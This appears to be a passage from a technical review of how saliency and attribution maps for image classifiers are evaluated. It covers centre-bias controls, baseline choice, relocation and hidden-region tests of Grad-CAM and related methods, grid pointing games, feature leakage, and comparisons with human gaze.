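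In a second test, Sturmfels and colleagues covered a box around each map's centre of mass. All the reference images scored about the same, and only slightly better than maps of random noise. High and low values balance out across a random map, so its centre of mass is almost exactly in the middle of the picture, where the object usually is. The noise therefore served as a centre map, which made it a stronger control than it seemed. The researchers recognised that central objects might explain the result, and did not name a best reference.

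Newer results confirm that the choice of baseline can change which attribution method scores best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three methods on 500 ImageNet samples with ResNet-18. Guided integrated gradients and the paper's own spectral version replace the straight path of standard integrated gradients with a different one. The scores are DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

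| Method | Zero reference | Mean reference | Blurred reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the reference from zero to a blurred copy almost doubles the score of integrated gradients. The spectral method scores highest with the zero and blurred references, but guided integrated gradients scores highest with the mean. Integrated gradients comes last with the zero and mean references and second with the blurred one. The spectral method's lead over integrated gradients is about 19 times as large with the zero reference as with the blurred one.

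The paper concludes that its method is robust to the choice of baseline, since its scores vary least. Stable scores are useful for a benchmark, but they don't guarantee stable maps, because quite different pixel rankings could produce similar insertion and deletion scores.

Insertion and deletion also need a fill for the pixels they remove, and that fill has all the problems of a reference image. If the fill is black, for example, deleting a black pixel changes nothing. Papers therefore need to state the fill clearly. *READ* gives it as the dataset mean in the main text but as the clip mean in the appendix.

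### Criteria for a fair comparison

A control map should match the positions of objects in the dataset, not the habits of human gaze. Clarke and Tatler's proportions describe where people look in photographs, and objects in a classification dataset may have a different spread. With annotated boxes, a researcher can calculate the control directly:

$$C(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,p\text{ lies inside a box in image }i\,\big]$$

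$C(p)$ is the share of images in which position $p$ belongs to an object. In the pointing game, a fixed map that always points at $p$ scores exactly $C(p)$, so the highest value of $C$ is the best score possible without using the image. The boxes used to build the control should come from images outside the test set, because otherwise the control would be using information that the attribution methods lack. For the pedestrian scenes in Clarke and Tatler's data, the control map might form a band instead of a blob.

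The second control should consist of the method's own maps for other images, in the spirit of the shuffled ROC area and of Grabska-Barwińska's comparison. If $S(M_j,i)$ is the score on image $i$ of the map made for image $j$, the part of the score that depends on having the right image is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[S(M_i,i)-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}S(M_j,i)\right]$$

For a fixed map, $\Delta$ is exactly zero. Unlike a central blob, this control includes any off-centre pattern, grid or bright border that the method adds to every map. It doesn't detect maps that only follow edges, because another photograph has its edges elsewhere. The controls should therefore also include an edge detector's output. A small $\Delta$ doesn't prove that the map is wrong, since the classifier may give more weight to the same positions in every image.

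Researchers should treat borders the same way in every map, including the controls. If one method leaves a blank margin 20 pixels wide, they should exclude those 20 pixels from all the maps before ranking pixels or finding the highest point. Otherwise the method with the margin gains an advantage when objects are central. Objects near the edge may still matter to the question, so researchers should exclude as small an area as possible and report its size with the results.

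For methods that need a reference image, the results should cover several references with different weaknesses, such as black, a blurred copy and a sample of training images. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark result reversed when they inverted the colours, which a test with a single encoding and reference would have missed. Each reference should have a separate score, because an average would hide a change in the ranking of the methods. At least one deletion or insertion test should use a fill that differs from all the references, so that no method benefits from a reference that matches the fill.

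## Tests that move, hide or combine content

Researchers can require an attribution method to outscore a control map. They can also change the image or the network so that they know part of the correct map in advance.

### Moving an object

In the ideal relocation test, the researcher moves an object within the image, the classifier's output stays the same, and the map moves with the object. In the simplest version, an operation $T$ shifts the whole image by a fixed distance, and whatever leaves one side reappears on the other. If $s_c$ is the class score and $m(x)$ the map for image $x$, the requirement is

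$$s_c(Tx)=s_c(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(Tx)=T\,m(x)$$

When content moves within an image, the gradient map has to move with it only if the score stays the same for that image and for every slightly altered version of it. Differentiating both sides of $s_c(Tx)=s_c(x)$, where $T$ moves the content, then gives $\nabla s_c(Tx)=T\,\nabla s_c(x)$. Equal scores for a single image are not enough. For example, in a linear classifier with weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, a spot of light adds 2 to the score in either the second or the fourth position. When the spot moves from one to the other, the gradient map correctly stays at 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, while gradient times input changes from 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 0, 2, 0.

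A uniform map also meets the requirement that the map shift with the object, because shifting a uniform map does not change it. The researcher therefore has to check that the map marked the object before the move. An edge detector passes both checks, so passing them is not evidence that the map depends on the trained weights.

If the output changes, a failure is ambiguous. Suppose the total attribution on a bird falls from 6 in the centre to 3 in the corner. The method may give low scores to everything near the border, or the bird may really contribute less to the score there. To tell these apart, the researcher can record two quantities at each position: the total attribution on the object, $A$, and the drop in the class score when plain background replaces the object, $D$. For a map of contributions, a simple summary is

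$$R=\frac{A_{\text{corner}}/A_{\text{centre}}}{D_{\text{corner}}/D_{\text{centre}}}$$

If $D$ also halves, from 8 to 4, $R$ is 1 and the map has changed in proportion to the bird's effect on the score. If $D$ stays at 8, $R$ is 0.5 and the map understates the bird's effect in the corner. The ratio is unstable when $D$ is close to zero, so the test needs objects that clearly affect the score in both places. The same record would help interpret the corner-shift benchmark from *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*.

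Moving an object also adds an outline where it is pasted, often a mismatch in lighting, and new content where the old hole is filled. Pasting the object back into its original place shows how much of the change comes from the editing. Resizing the object to fit a corner removes detail, and Fatima and colleagues found that size affected accuracy more than position did.

Testing a coarse map requires shifting the object by a large distance. When each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 32 pixels, an object that moves by 10 pixels may stay in the same cell. A shift of 32 or 64 pixels keeps the object aligned with the grid and should move the map's peak by one or two cells.

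Cropping moves the object within the frame without leaving a seam, but it can cut the object off. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *AIM*. Their method adds a component to a classifier. From class labels alone, this component learns which positions in the feature maps the classifier may use, and it blanks the rest. After seeing the masks for bird photographs, they tested whether the masks simply favoured the centre by cropping each test photograph around one of four off-centre points, chosen at random.

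The accuracy of ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network, fell from 87.9 per cent on centred crops to 77.0 per cent on shifted ones. The accuracy of four versions with the masking component fell from 87.8–88.6 per cent to 79.1–79.3 per cent. Alshami and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't rely on a centre bias, and add that the example masks were still on the birds.

The accuracies don't establish this, because the crops sometimes removed the bird's body and left only its legs, as the paper acknowledges. The 11-point drop therefore combines the effects of position and missing parts. The masked networks' lead grew from less than 1 point to about 2, but they may just be better at recognising part of a bird. A cleaner test would use crops that contain the whole bird and measure how much of each mask lies inside the bird's outline.

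### Measuring the share of a spatial prior

Relocation tests examine one object at a time. The measure below gives a single number for how much structure a whole collection of maps shares. It is this report's own illustration, not an established score.

Divide each map into $K$ cells, with non-negative scores that add up to 1. If $M_j$ is the map for image $j$ and $\bar M$ the average of all $N$ maps, the share of the spatial prior is

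$$P=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar M(k)-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M_j(k)-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

The numerator is the squared deviation of the average map from a uniform map, and the denominator is the mean squared deviation of the individual maps from that uniform map. $P$ is 1 if all the maps are identical (and not uniform), and 0 if their average is uniform.

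For example, the four-cell maps (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) have an average of (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). Each cell of the average differs from 0.25 by 0.15, so the numerator is 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09. Each map has a squared deviation of 0.0225 + 0.0625 + 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.11. The share is 0.09/0.11, or about 82 per cent. The other 0.02 comes from differences between the two maps.

A real test needs many more images, because $P$ is about $1/N$ by chance even if the $N$ maps have nothing in common. That is 50 per cent for two maps and 0.1 per cent for a thousand.

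Even with thousands of images, the number means little unless objects are spread evenly over positions. Two quite different methods could have produced the maps in the example:

- One method puts a glow of (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) on every map and adds 0.2 in the object's cell. The objects were in the second and third cells.
- The other adds no glow. It gives 0.5 to the cell with an animal's head, 0.3 to the cell with its body and 0.1 to each empty cell. Both animals filled the middle two cells, and they faced in opposite directions.

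The two methods give different shares when the objects are spread out. If objects appear equally often in all four cells, the first method's average map becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15) and its share is 0.04/0.07, or 57 per cent. If animals appear in the left pair of cells as often as in the right pair, and face each way equally often, the second method's average map is uniform and its share is zero. A method can therefore have a share of 82 per cent on centred photographs without having a spatial prior.

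On ImageNet, $P$ would be high even for a perfectly faithful method because most objects are near the middle. Pasting objects on plain textures at every position, as Chew and colleagues did for two sets of positions, removes this problem. A high $P$ would then be evidence of a bias toward certain positions in either the method or the classifier.

### Hiding part of the image from the network

Nobody knows the complete correct attribution map for a trained network, but a researcher can build a network that cannot use part of the image, so that any attribution to that part is an error. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, used such a network to test class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM.

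These methods compute a weighted sum of feature maps, and most use a single weight for each map. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 at both the top and the bottom of the image, and the classifier multiplies the top value by 1 and the bottom value by 0, so the gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives both places a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, although the bottom has no effect on the output. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each position by its own gradient, gives the top a score of 2 and the bottom a score of 0.

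Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a more general result for an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear weights for the lower half of the pooled feature maps to zero and drew the filters and the remaining weights from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. For more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

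$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{GC}_{i,j}\right]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert \mathbf m\rVert_2$$

Here $V$ is the number of filters, $h\times w$ and $h'\times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and $\mathbf m$ is the image patch that the filters cover at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch contains anything brighter than black, including in the hidden half.

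The result is about averages over random networks. Before the final ReLU, the weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero. The ReLU removes the negative values, which makes the mean positive. In this network, the weight of each feature map doesn't depend on the filters, so a hidden patch and a visible patch with the same $\lVert \mathbf m\rVert_2$ have the same expected score.

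To see whether the problem survives training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16. They removed its last pooling layer, which left final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the bottom nine rows to the next layer. The five remaining rows still receive some information from pixels below them, because each cell covers a wide area of the image, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels (24 per cent) have no influence on the model's output.

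The network's first choice was correct for 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 71.5 per cent for an otherwise identical network without the block. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because the objects in these images are usually centred.

They then made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the hidden strip and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal on top of another. The score is the size of the map in the hidden strip as a percentage of its size over the whole image, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. A correct map scores zero. The last two rows give calculated values for maps that ignore the image.

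| Map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Uniform map | 49 | 49 |
| Central blob, standard deviation a quarter of the width | 26 | 26 |

Every method except HiResCAM put some attribution in the strip hidden from the network. The scores are ratios of square roots, which makes the errors look larger than they are. A score of 22.7 means that about 5 per cent of the map's summed squares lie in the hidden strip. Eigen-CAM did worst, probably because it uses only the main pattern in the feature maps and not the later layers, where the strip is blocked.

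Four methods besides HiResCAM scored lower than the central blob. The scores alone therefore can't show whether a method responded to the hidden animal or added a fixed pattern that extended into the strip. The theorem favours a response to the animal, since its bound grows with the brightness of the patch. Replacing the hidden animal with a blank strip would test this directly, because it changes the image without changing the network's output. If the false attribution disappears, it was a response to content that the network did not use, and averaging maps over many photographs would not have identified it.

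HiResCAM's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the test counts only false attribution, not omissions. The blocked cells have zero gradient, so the enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, but only the lowest 24 per cent has no possible influence on the output. Pixels in the band between, which covers 37 per cent of the image, can still affect the output through the cells above, yet HiResCAM gives them zero attribution.

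The study also covers a particular kind of classifier, one like VGG-16 that has separate weights for each position after its last convolutional layer, so averaging the gradient over positions loses information. In ResNet-50, the gradient at the last feature maps is the same at every position, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps and this error can't arise. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list extending their theory to ResNet-like networks as future work.

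### Grids in which one image counts

Researchers can also control the position of the evidence by combining several images. In the grid pointing game, an earlier test from *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021), the network receives a grid of images from different classes. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls in that class's cell. In a 2 by 2 grid, a uniform map scores 25 per cent. A blob in the middle of the grid gets the same score, so it loses the advantage it has on ordinary photographs.

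Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, explain why a low score is hard to interpret. The network computes each class score from the whole grid, so every cell can affect it. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the class score for the first breed, and a faithful map would then mark both dogs.

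*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, describes two stricter versions. In DiFull, the convolutional layers process each image separately and each image has its own final classifier, so pixels in the other cells cannot affect that classifier's output. DiPart is closer to an ordinary network. Each cell still has its own classifier, but units near a boundary can receive information from the neighbouring image.

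Rao and colleagues tested VGG-19 and ResNet-152 with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. They used only images that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. For DiFull and DiPart, they put images of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. A method that marks everything typical of the class, whether or not it affected the output, would mark both images.

In DiFull, every class activation method tested except Layer-CAM, including Grad-CAM, highlighted cells that could not affect the class score. As in the hidden-region study, this happened because the methods that failed apply a single weight to each feature map across all four cells.

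The gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients were nearly perfect in DiFull. This was almost guaranteed, because the derivative of an output with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, even if the network's weights are random. In the original grid test, where all the cells are connected, these methods' positive pixel-level attributions were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Covering parts of the image with a sliding patch also worked well in DiFull. RISE did poorly in every setting, because its random masks spread credit to pixels that happen to be visible alongside important ones.

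Grad-CAM's apparent advantage in the original test came partly from explaining only the last part of the network, where the feature maps already separate objects well. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at the same layer, the scores were comparable to Grad-CAM's. On VGG-19, blurring a pixel-level map from integrated gradients over a wide area raised its score above Grad-CAM's, which suggests that fine-grained noise had obscured the right information in the map. Blurring gradient times input worked on VGG-19 but not on ResNet, where layers that re-centre the activations appear to scramble the signs of the contributions.

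Layer-wise relevance propagation scored highly at every depth in the original test, but only with suitable rules. It can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues point out that someone could therefore construct an equivalent network in which relevance flows into a disconnected cell.

Grids are less informative about position within a cell. Each image in DiFull has its own padded border, so a bright centre caused by padding would appear in all four cells without changing each cell's share of the attribution.

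### Two blocks and one digit

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, use training data in which the position of the informative content varies. Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

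The trained networks were 99.99 per cent accurate, and blanking the uninformative block almost never changed the predicted class. Even so, the gradient maps marked both that block and the digit. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, the maps marked only the digit. The earlier maps had therefore marked the lines in the uninformative block because digits appeared in that position in other training images. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage.

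A gradient map can reflect a spatial prior that comes from the training data. This has been proved in a simplified setting where the input has $d$ blocks and the informative signal is always in one of the first $d/2$. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient has the same magnitude in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest. Its gradient map therefore shows where the signal could appear, but not where it is in a given image.

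BlockMNIST works as a relocation test with two positions. The networks recognise the digit equally well in both, but the gradient map doesn't move with it. The map is misleading if the user takes it to show what produced this answer, but it may be right as a measure of sensitivity, because the network has to respond to a digit in either position.

Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked the uninformative block too. An occlusion map records actual changes in the output, so covering part of the lines must have changed the class score, even though blanking the whole block rarely changed the label. At least some of the attribution to the lines was therefore correct.

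In networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their input, by contrast, the gradient maps marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues left open how such training prevents leakage.

They also tested gradient maps on ordinary images by training one new network on only the highest-ranked pixels of each image and another on only the lowest-ranked pixels. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy when less than about 40 per cent of the pixels were kept. On Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the gradient maps of a standard network did no better than the gradient map of a linear model, which is the same for every image. Retraining avoids testing a network on images unlike its training data, but it measures how well a new network can identify the class from the pixels, and the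 original network may have used other pixels.

### What the tests isolate

The tests check for different kinds of dependence, so a method can pass one and fail another. The table covers the tests above and those that use blank inputs, random weights or a different target class.

| Test | Dependence it isolates | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or noise input | Fixed pattern from the network and the method, without image content | The average map is flat on these inputs | Patterns that appear only with photographs. Gradient times input is zero on a black image whatever the network does |
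| Relocation | Image dependence, in particular on an object's position | The map follows the object as closely as the classifier does | Whether the map depends on the trained weights, since an edge detector also passes |
| Hidden region | Dependence on pixels that can't affect the output | The map gives those pixels no credit | Whether it misses pixels that matter, and whether the result holds for unaltered networks |
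| Image grid with separate classifiers | Dependence on images that can't affect the chosen output | The attribution stays in the right cell | Where it should fall within the cell, and whether every cell has the same built-in pattern |
| Random weights | Weight dependence | The trained weights affect the map | Whether the map reports their effect correctly, and whether it has a spatial prior |
| Changed target class | Class dependence | The map differs between classes | Whether it depends on the image. A failure may mean that both classes rely on the same evidence |

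## Whether the evidence from human gaze carries over to networks

Research on human gaze gives a good reason to compare attribution maps with a map that ignores the image. But it doesn't show that attribution maps consist mainly of a spatial prior, because eye-tracking data don't measure how large that prior is in networks.

### The case for a content-blind control

The argument from gaze to attribution maps has three premises and a conclusion:

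1. A model of gaze that ignored the picture predicted fixations better than saliency maps computed from the picture's features.
2. Researchers often judge attribution maps on photographs whose objects are mostly in the middle.
3. If a map that ignores the image can reach a certain score, that score doesn't show that an attribution map tracks content.
4. Researchers who score attribution maps therefore need to score a content-blind control map as well.

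The first premise is Tatler and Vincent's result, and several studies support the second. Fatima and colleagues found that most ImageNet objects lie near the middle. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) notes that datasets built around single objects often centre those objects by design. Datasets of questions about images can have the same bias. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) points out that people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so they were likely to ask about conspicuous objects in the middle.

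The pointing game illustrates the third premise. A method that always points at the centre of the image scores far higher on PASCAL VOC than on COCO, so a hit rate that on COCO is strong evidence of a response to content can be no evidence at all on PASCAL VOC. Without this centre control, a reader can't tell how strong the evidence from a hit rate is.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. Tatler and Vincent's result is a precedent that makes the worry realistic, because a content-blind model outperformed content-based ones in a neighbouring field. But even if their model's whole advantage came from knowing the viewer's current fixation, attribution scores on centred photographs would still need a control.

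An attribution map that only matches the centre map's score may still track image content, as integrated gradients did in the video experiments. It tied with the centre map at pointing, but its maps changed when the network's weights changed.

### What the stronger conclusion would need

Attribution maps mainly reflect a spatial prior only if the fixed pattern accounts for most of the variation in the maps that networks produce. No result about human gaze can establish this, because every such result would be the same if networks had no spatial prior.

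Another difference is that the central bias in the eye-tracking experiments was in the viewers, and the saliency maps often did badly because they were not central enough. Hayes and Henderson's worst performer, AIM, had the weakest central bias of the models. The viewers' gaze corresponds to the classifier's dependence on each part of the image, and the saliency map corresponds to the attribution map. If the result carried over exactly, classifiers would depend mostly on the middle of the image and attribution maps would be wrong because they responded too much to content, which is nearly the opposite of the stronger conclusion.

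### Where eyes and classifiers differ

Models of human gaze can be checked against eye-tracking data, which record where people looked. Attribution maps have no equivalent record, but researchers can intervene on a classifier in ways that they can't on a viewer. They can replace its weights, change its padding, cut the connections from part of the image, and show it the same picture repeatedly without earlier showings affecting its response. They can therefore measure how strongly the classifier responds at each position instead of inferring this from human gaze.

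The causes of the two biases also differ. Several proposed causes of central gaze are motor habits or viewing strategies, which a standard classifier lacks because it processes the whole image at once. The classifier's bias has other causes, such as zero padding, that don't apply to people.

Some networks select which parts of an image to process. Pan and colleagues trained one to classify small images from a sequence of 12 glimpses and compared its glimpse path with human fixations on the same images. They also scored a policy that kept all 12 glimpses at the centre.

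| Policy | Distance from human path (lower is better) | Standardised human fixation density (higher is better) | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a corner | 2,024 | −0.05 | 0.541 |
| Always the centre | 702 | 1.15 | 0.652 |
| Network with the best corrected score | 836 | 0.40 | 0.681 |

The network beat the centre policy only on ROC area. Pan and colleagues propose a corrected score that subtracts the centre policy's result and adds up to 0.1 for human-like movement. The best network scored 0.029, which the movement bonus alone could explain. Gaze research transfers most directly to networks of this kind, and they clearly need a centre control. But the result concerns sequences of glimpses, which an ordinary classifier doesn't make.

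A model with the same goal as a person does not necessarily have the same central bias. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared human fixations with the points given by two vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. On images without the search target, people looked near the centre both when viewing freely and, to a lesser extent, when searching. The models' points were centred only in free viewing.

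Photographers' habit of centring their subjects is one cause of central bias that people and classifiers share. Centred photographs draw viewers' eyes to the middle and can teach a classifier to expect objects there. It is therefore reasonable to look for a central bias in networks, but we can't infer how strongly centring affects a classifier's weights from how strongly it affects viewers.

Alsallakh and colleagues also compare the greater influence of central pixels in convolutional networks with foveation in human vision, and suggest that the two effects may be similar in nature. Both give one region more processing than the rest, but the fovea moves with the eye, while the region that most influences the network stays in the middle of the frame. The comparison fits best when a picture appears too briefly for the viewer to move their eyes. In ordinary viewing, the fovea explains why people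 have to point their eyes at things, but not why they point them at the middle. So even if the two effects were closely alike, that would not show that networks share the human bias towards *fixating* the centre.

### How two maps can agree without sharing content

Many studies correlate human attention maps with network attribution maps directly instead of reasoning by analogy from human gaze. If both maps are concentrated near the image centre, the correlation can be high even if they depend on quite different things.

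Suppose that a human map and a network map of the same image are

$$H = C + U, \qquad N = C + V$$

where $C$ is a central pattern common to both, and $U$ and $V$ are their responses to content. Across positions, $C$ has a variance of 3, $U$ and $V$ have a variance of 1 each, and all three are uncorrelated. The covariance of the maps is then 3 and each map's variance is 4, so

$$r_{HN} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{4}} = 0.75$$

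The human and network maps correlate at 0.75 even though they have no content in common. The central pattern alone correlates with the human map at 3/(√3 × √4), or 0.87. A plain blob would therefore match the human map better than a network map that contained the same blob plus the network's own response to content.

The partial correlation removes the part of the agreement that the central pattern explains:

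$$r_{HN\cdot C} = \frac{r_{HN} - r_{HC}\,r_{NC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HC}^2)(1-r_{NC}^2)}}$$

In the example, $r_{HC}$ and $r_{NC}$ are both 0.87. Their product, 0.75, equals the raw correlation, so the partial correlation is zero. If the maps shared half of the variance in their responses to content, the raw correlation would rise only to 0.875, while the partial correlation would rise to 0.5.

### What remains after correcting for the centre

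Das and colleagues asked people to answer questions about blurred pictures by sharpening the areas they needed, then compared those areas with the attention of two kinds of question-answering network. Attention weights control how much information a network takes from each region at one step. Later steps may not use that information, so attention weights are not strictly attribution maps. But a shared bias toward the centre of the picture can inflate the measured agreement between people and networks with either kind of map.

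The networks' rank correlations with the human maps were between 0.25 and 0.26, while different people's maps correlated with one another at 0.62. An image saliency model by Judd and colleagues, which had no access to the question, reached 0.50 against the human maps. A synthetic central map, which used neither the picture nor the question, reached 0.46.

To correct for central bias, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the central map. The networks' correlations fell to between 0.04 and 0.11, and the saliency model's fell to −0.06. They took this as a promising sign for the networks, the best of which now scored higher than the saliency model. But the correction keeps only cases where people looked away from the middle. A central map can't score above zero on those cases, and any map with some central bias scores lower, even if its content is right.

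A partial correlation would have penalized the saliency model less. The model correlated with the central map at 0.877, so its partial correlation with people, controlling for that map, is about 0.22. This figure is rough because it uses averages over many images, but it suggests that the model's maps contained relevant content that the correction hid.

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared two newer models with the same collection of human maps and found rank correlations of about −0.20. These figures have no centre correction, but a map dominated by a central blob should correlate positively with the human maps, as the synthetic one did. The negative correlations are therefore evidence against a dominant central pattern in these two models, but not against a fixed pattern elsewhere, such as at the borders.

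Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, compared attribution maps with human responses to 25 photographs. They collected six human measures, including ratings of how recognisable each patch was, memory for the position of a dot, and fixations in three viewing tasks, and combined them into one map per photograph. The best network map, from an early convolutional network called AlexNet, correlated with the combined human map at 0.71.

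These correlations don't distinguish between maps that agree because they favour the centre of the image and maps that agree because they respond to the same content. Langlois and colleagues also blurred each kind of map by the amount that gave the highest correlation. They got almost the same results when they chose the blur on half of the photographs and tested it on the rest, so the blur was not overfitted. But blurring removes detail and leaves the broad layout, including any central pattern. GBVS, which has no trained network, predicted the human maps about as well.

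Their masking experiments isolate content better. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second through a mask that revealed about half of it, and recognised it better when the mask came from the network's map for that photograph than from its map for another. However, the researchers used only substitute masks that correlated below 0.4 with the right one. Two maps that share a strong centre, as in the example above, would correlate at 0.75, so this rule would have excluded the substitutes that were as centred as the right mask.

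In the reverse experiment, networks classified photographs through human maps, and each photograph's own map was compared with maps from all 24 other photographs. The photograph's own map still worked better for every human measure. This is good evidence that people and networks can use some of the same regions, beyond a shared preference for the middle of the image. It does not show whether any attribution method correctly identifies the regions the networks need.

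Figueroa-Flores, Berga and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency for Free*, found a similar overlap without an attribution method. They added a branch to an ImageNet classifier that produces a map for each image and uses it to strengthen some positions in the feature maps. They trained the branch only to improve classification, yet its maps were competitive with models trained on eye-tracking data at predicting human fixations. Adding a central bias improved the predictions on most of the datasets where viewers' gaze was more central, so the branch's own maps were probably less centred than the viewers' gaze. This is another reason not to infer the size of one bias from the other.

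The most thorough correction comes from Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They recorded the gaze of 49 people who looked at 200 photographs and described either the whole scene or what one person in it was attending to (the social task). They also trained four captioning networks, each with a different combination of a convolutional network or vision transformer to process the image and a transformer or LSTM (an older recurrent design) to write the caption. Their centre prior for each photograph was the average fixation map of the other 199.

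The table gives each map's agreement with gaze as a percentage of the agreement between people, before and after a partial correlation removed the centre prior. Molmo and Qwen are much larger vision-language models, and spectral residual is a saliency model that marks statistically unusual parts of an image.

| Map | Social, before | Social, after | Whole scene, before | Whole scene, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
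| Convolutional + LSTM | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| Vision transformer + LSTM | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| Convolutional + transformer | 74 | 54 | 61 | 48 |
| Vision transformer + transformer | 57 | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |
| GBVS | 76 | 20 | 92 | 21 |
| Spectral residual | 68 | 60 | 77 | 72 |
| Edge strength | 67 | 53 | 80 | 66 |
| Centre prior | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |

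When people described the whole scene, the centre prior matched their gaze better than any of the four trained networks. After the correction, all four still agreed with gaze to some degree, so their maps contain relevant content. But the ranking changed, and GBVS fell from 92 to 21 per cent. Its maps were nearly identical to the centre prior, with a correlation of 0.93, so it is harder to interpret its good performance in Langlois and colleagues' study as evidence that its maps match gaze because of image content.

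Even after the centre is removed, agreement with human gaze is not enough to show that a map reflects what a network learned. In the whole-scene task, a map of edge strength kept 66 per cent of its agreement, more than any of the four trained networks. The comparison favours edges somewhat, because Christian and colleagues blurred the edge map by the amount that worked best for it and left the networks' maps unblurred. Molmo kept nearly all its agreement, but its maps were also the most edge-like of any model's.

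The best-aligned of the four networks also had almost uniform attention. The two with LSTMs spread their attention over the equivalent of about 195 of 196 patches, while people's gaze covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so tiny differences between patches were enough for a high score. Christian and colleagues add that diffuse maps may have an advantage because people explore a new picture before they know what matters, while the network processes every patch at once.

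### Resemblance to people as a standard

Some researchers favour explanations that resemble human attention. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) argues that a model with human attentional biases is easier to interpret because the psychological concepts that explain gaze also apply to its attention maps. Langlois and colleagues also see practical advantages for interpretability in more human-like networks, though they warn of importing undesirable biases.

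People recognise objects well, so the evidence they use is a reasonable first guess at what a competent classifier uses. If a map for "junco" marks only the sky, the user has reason to investigate.

The opposing view is that an attribution map should be judged only by how faithfully it reflects the classifier. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* states that a model's attention "does not need to be aligned with human attention". If a classifier recognises dogs by a watermark in the corner, ranking maps by their resemblance to gaze favours an unfaithful map that outlines the dog, even though attribution maps are meant to expose such cases.

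The results for particular methods support the same conclusion. In Langlois and colleagues' study, maps based on guided backpropagation resembled the human maps most, with an average correlation of 0.51, while class activation methods such as Grad-CAM averaged 0.27. Adebayo and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation maps barely changed when they randomised the network, while Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Judging methods by their resemblance to human maps would therefore favour the one that depended less on the trained weights.

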